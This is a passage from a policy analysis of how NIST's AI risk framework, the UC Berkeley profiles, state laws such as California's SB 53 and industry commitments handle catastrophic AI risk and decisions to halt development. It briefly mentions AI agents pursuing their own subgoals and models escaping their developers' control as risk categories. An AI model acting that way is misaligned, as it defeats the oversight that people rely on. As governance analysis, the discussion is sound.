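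Comparing a model with a search engine is a way to judge marginal risk, the danger that a system adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the baseline for such comparisons can shift. If each developer compares its new model with the models already on the market, the total risk can keep growing without any single release looking dangerous. For example, if each of ten releases raises the chance of an attack by 10% over the one before, together they multiply the chance by about 2.6.

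### The UC Berkeley profile

The UC Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI goes further. It follows the numbering of NIST's subcategories, but NIST neither wrote it nor has adopted it. Version 1.1, the first annual update, came out in 2025. According to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, the profile's authors include Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke, who wrote the 2022 paper on high-consequence risks and then lobbied NIST to include more of it. In the profile, they and their colleagues could write the guidance that NIST had left out.

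Three subcategories show the difference:

- **MAP 1.5.** NIST calls for organizations to determine and document their risk tolerances. The Berkeley profile asks developers to set thresholds that will prevent unacceptable risks, and quotes the cessation provision as NIST's own example of what is unacceptable. This joins two passages that NIST left in separate parts of the framework.
- **MANAGE 1.1.** NIST calls for a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed. The Berkeley researchers list a set of high-priority steps, such as looking for foreseeable misuse and for potentially catastrophic impacts, and ask developers to check them whenever they make a go/no-go decision, particularly before a major new stage or investment.
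- **MANAGE 1.3.** NIST names the four general responses to risk. The Berkeley researchers name specific controls, including independent audits, releasing a model in stages, and increasing its scale in increments during development so that the developer can test it along the way.

The change to MANAGE 1.1 is probably the most useful, because a developer who follows the Berkeley profile must look for catastrophic impacts before making the decision.

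The Berkeley profile is as voluntary as the framework, though, and has less official standing. A company can tell its customers that it uses NIST's framework without having read the profile. The profile shows that people can turn NIST's general wording into definite steps without contradicting it, which answers the complaint that the framework is too vague to build on, but it also shows how much work the framework left to do.

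Some of the same researchers have since written a separate profile for AI agents, which act with some independence. The profile is 67 pages long and dates from February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The researchers argue that agents can generate and pursue their own subsidiary goals, and so present risks that guidance centered on models cannot adequately address. This work is moving further from NIST's own text, because loss of control is one of the subjects that NIST's evidence rule tends to exclude.

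### The plan for critical infrastructure

NIST's next profile is for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated April 7, outlines what NIST intended the profile to cover. It does not mention catastrophic, severe or cascading failures, though NIST could have used the profile to address severe harm.

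The profile is to address several protections that would help prevent catastrophes, including "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation". A system degrades gracefully if it loses abilities gradually instead of collapsing, and it is fail-safe if it goes into a harmless state when something breaks. Examples include robots with redundant safety systems, and software that visibly performs worse under bad conditions and alerts a human supervisor.

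Most of these protect against the failure of one system, but a cascade can happen even when every system fails safely. For example, if 50 power stations use the same AI controller and an unusual reading reaches all of them at once, each controller could shut its station down, as its designers intended. The stations would be undamaged, but the region would have no electricity.

One of Sheh and Stanley's examples comes close to this problem. They describe AI models of data centers that keep the centers running in an emergency "without overloading fragile utility infrastructure". They also want the profile to encourage cooperation across the supply chain, which might reveal that many operators depend on the same component. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST similarly warns about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations rely on the same model and so could fail together.

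The finished profile may still address cascades, since the concept note is only a plan and NIST invited comments on gaps in existing guidance. But nothing in the concept note suggests that NIST intends to correct the sorting rule in version 1.0, which might give a low initial priority to the grid-balancing system, the kind of system this profile is meant for.

### State laws

At least two states refer to NIST's work in laws they passed in 2025.

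The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as in systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. This gives companies a reason to use the profile, but the plan to halt is one of more than 200 suggestions, and a court could easily find that a company without such a plan had "substantially" complied.

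Montana's law requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of NIST's framework or a comparable standard. Operators develop this policy after deploying the system, and therefore after the first go/no-go decision.

The Colorado act that *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes, which let companies cite the framework in their defense, is no longer in force.

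Neither the Texas law nor the Montana law makes the cessation provision binding. They refer to the framework or a profile as a whole, and most of what it contains is optional, so a company that must "consider" it does not thereby have a duty to stop.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California took a different approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which also took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Unlike NIST, California's legislature defined catastrophic risk. For a risk to qualify:

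- It must be "foreseeable and material".
- The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm must come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

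The definition settles whether a harm is large enough to count. In the virus case, the developer's advisers were worried about an outbreak killing more than 1,000 people, and nobody could argue that this was too small. The definition also gives the staff specific events to look for.

The California definition answers only half of the question that NIST left open, because the statute gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". It also puts an attack that injures 51 people in the same class as a pandemic that kills a million, a problem that most impact scales share.

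In other respects, California's definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic". If an AI system balancing a power grid malfunctioned and caused a long blackout that killed hundreds of people, that might not qualify, because ordinary malfunctions are not on the definition's list. Medical software that killed 500 patients one at a time would not qualify either. Both could be catastrophic under version 1.0, which sets no limits on the word's meaning. A definition that a court can apply will usually miss some cases, so an organization using NIST's framework would do well to adopt California's numerical thresholds but not its list.

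SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they reduce the danger. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not order a developer to stop when a catastrophic risk is present. Large developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which gives them a reason to mention NIST.

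If a developer promises in its published framework to stop in certain circumstances, the law makes that promise enforceable. The developer can still change the promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. NIST has no comparable requirements.

How much this achieves will depend on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. That seems likely, since the largest developers will probably not write a separate safety policy for California.

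### What developers use instead

There is little sign that frontier developers built their safety policies on the cessation provision or MAP 5.1. Some may mention the framework in general terms, especially now that California asks about standards. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds, rather than estimates of likelihood and severity, to decide which risks to accept.

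The developer in the virus example could have set such a limit before running its test, for instance by deciding not to release any model with which more than 3 of 20 novices could write a workable plan. Eight did, so the model would have been over the limit, and the advisers would not have had to agree on the yearly chance of an outbreak. This is a more practical rule than anything in MAP 5.1. Setting the limit still depends on the rating, though, because the only good reason to choose 3 instead of 6 is a belief about how likely a disaster would be and how many people it would kill.

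The closest industry counterpart to the cessation provision is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

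This is clearer than NIST's sentence because each company has to say in advance where its limit is. But the company still chooses the limit, as it does under NIST's sentence. It can also change its mind, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

### The revision of version 1.0

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) listed this task in a March presentation with others from the plan, including building evaluations of AI related to national security. The government is therefore still interested in dangerous capabilities, but it has assigned that work separately from the framework.

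By early December 2026, NIST had not released a revised text. When NIST updated its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page on September 30, it asked for comments on a new framework for evaluating AI systems but did not mention a revised risk management framework. The cessation provision, MAP 5.1 and the other passages on severe harm still read as they did in January 2023.

A narrow revision would leave these passages unchanged, but a broader one might remove some of them. The Playbook's examples of toxic spills and explosions are under MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. An editor searching for references to climate change would look there and might cut more than the request requires. In the Generative AI Profile, the one action under MAP 5.1 that calls for ranking risks by likelihood and impact is about misinformation, so extending the same edits to the profile could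 remove it.

NIST could also use the opportunity to add a definition or a scale, as the framework's critics want. The White House did not ask for that, and the trade bodies' letter of February 2026 weighs against it.

Whatever NIST decides will have some legal effect, because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile and the Montana law refers to the latest version of the framework. An edit by NIST could therefore change what companies in those states need to consider without a vote in either legislature.
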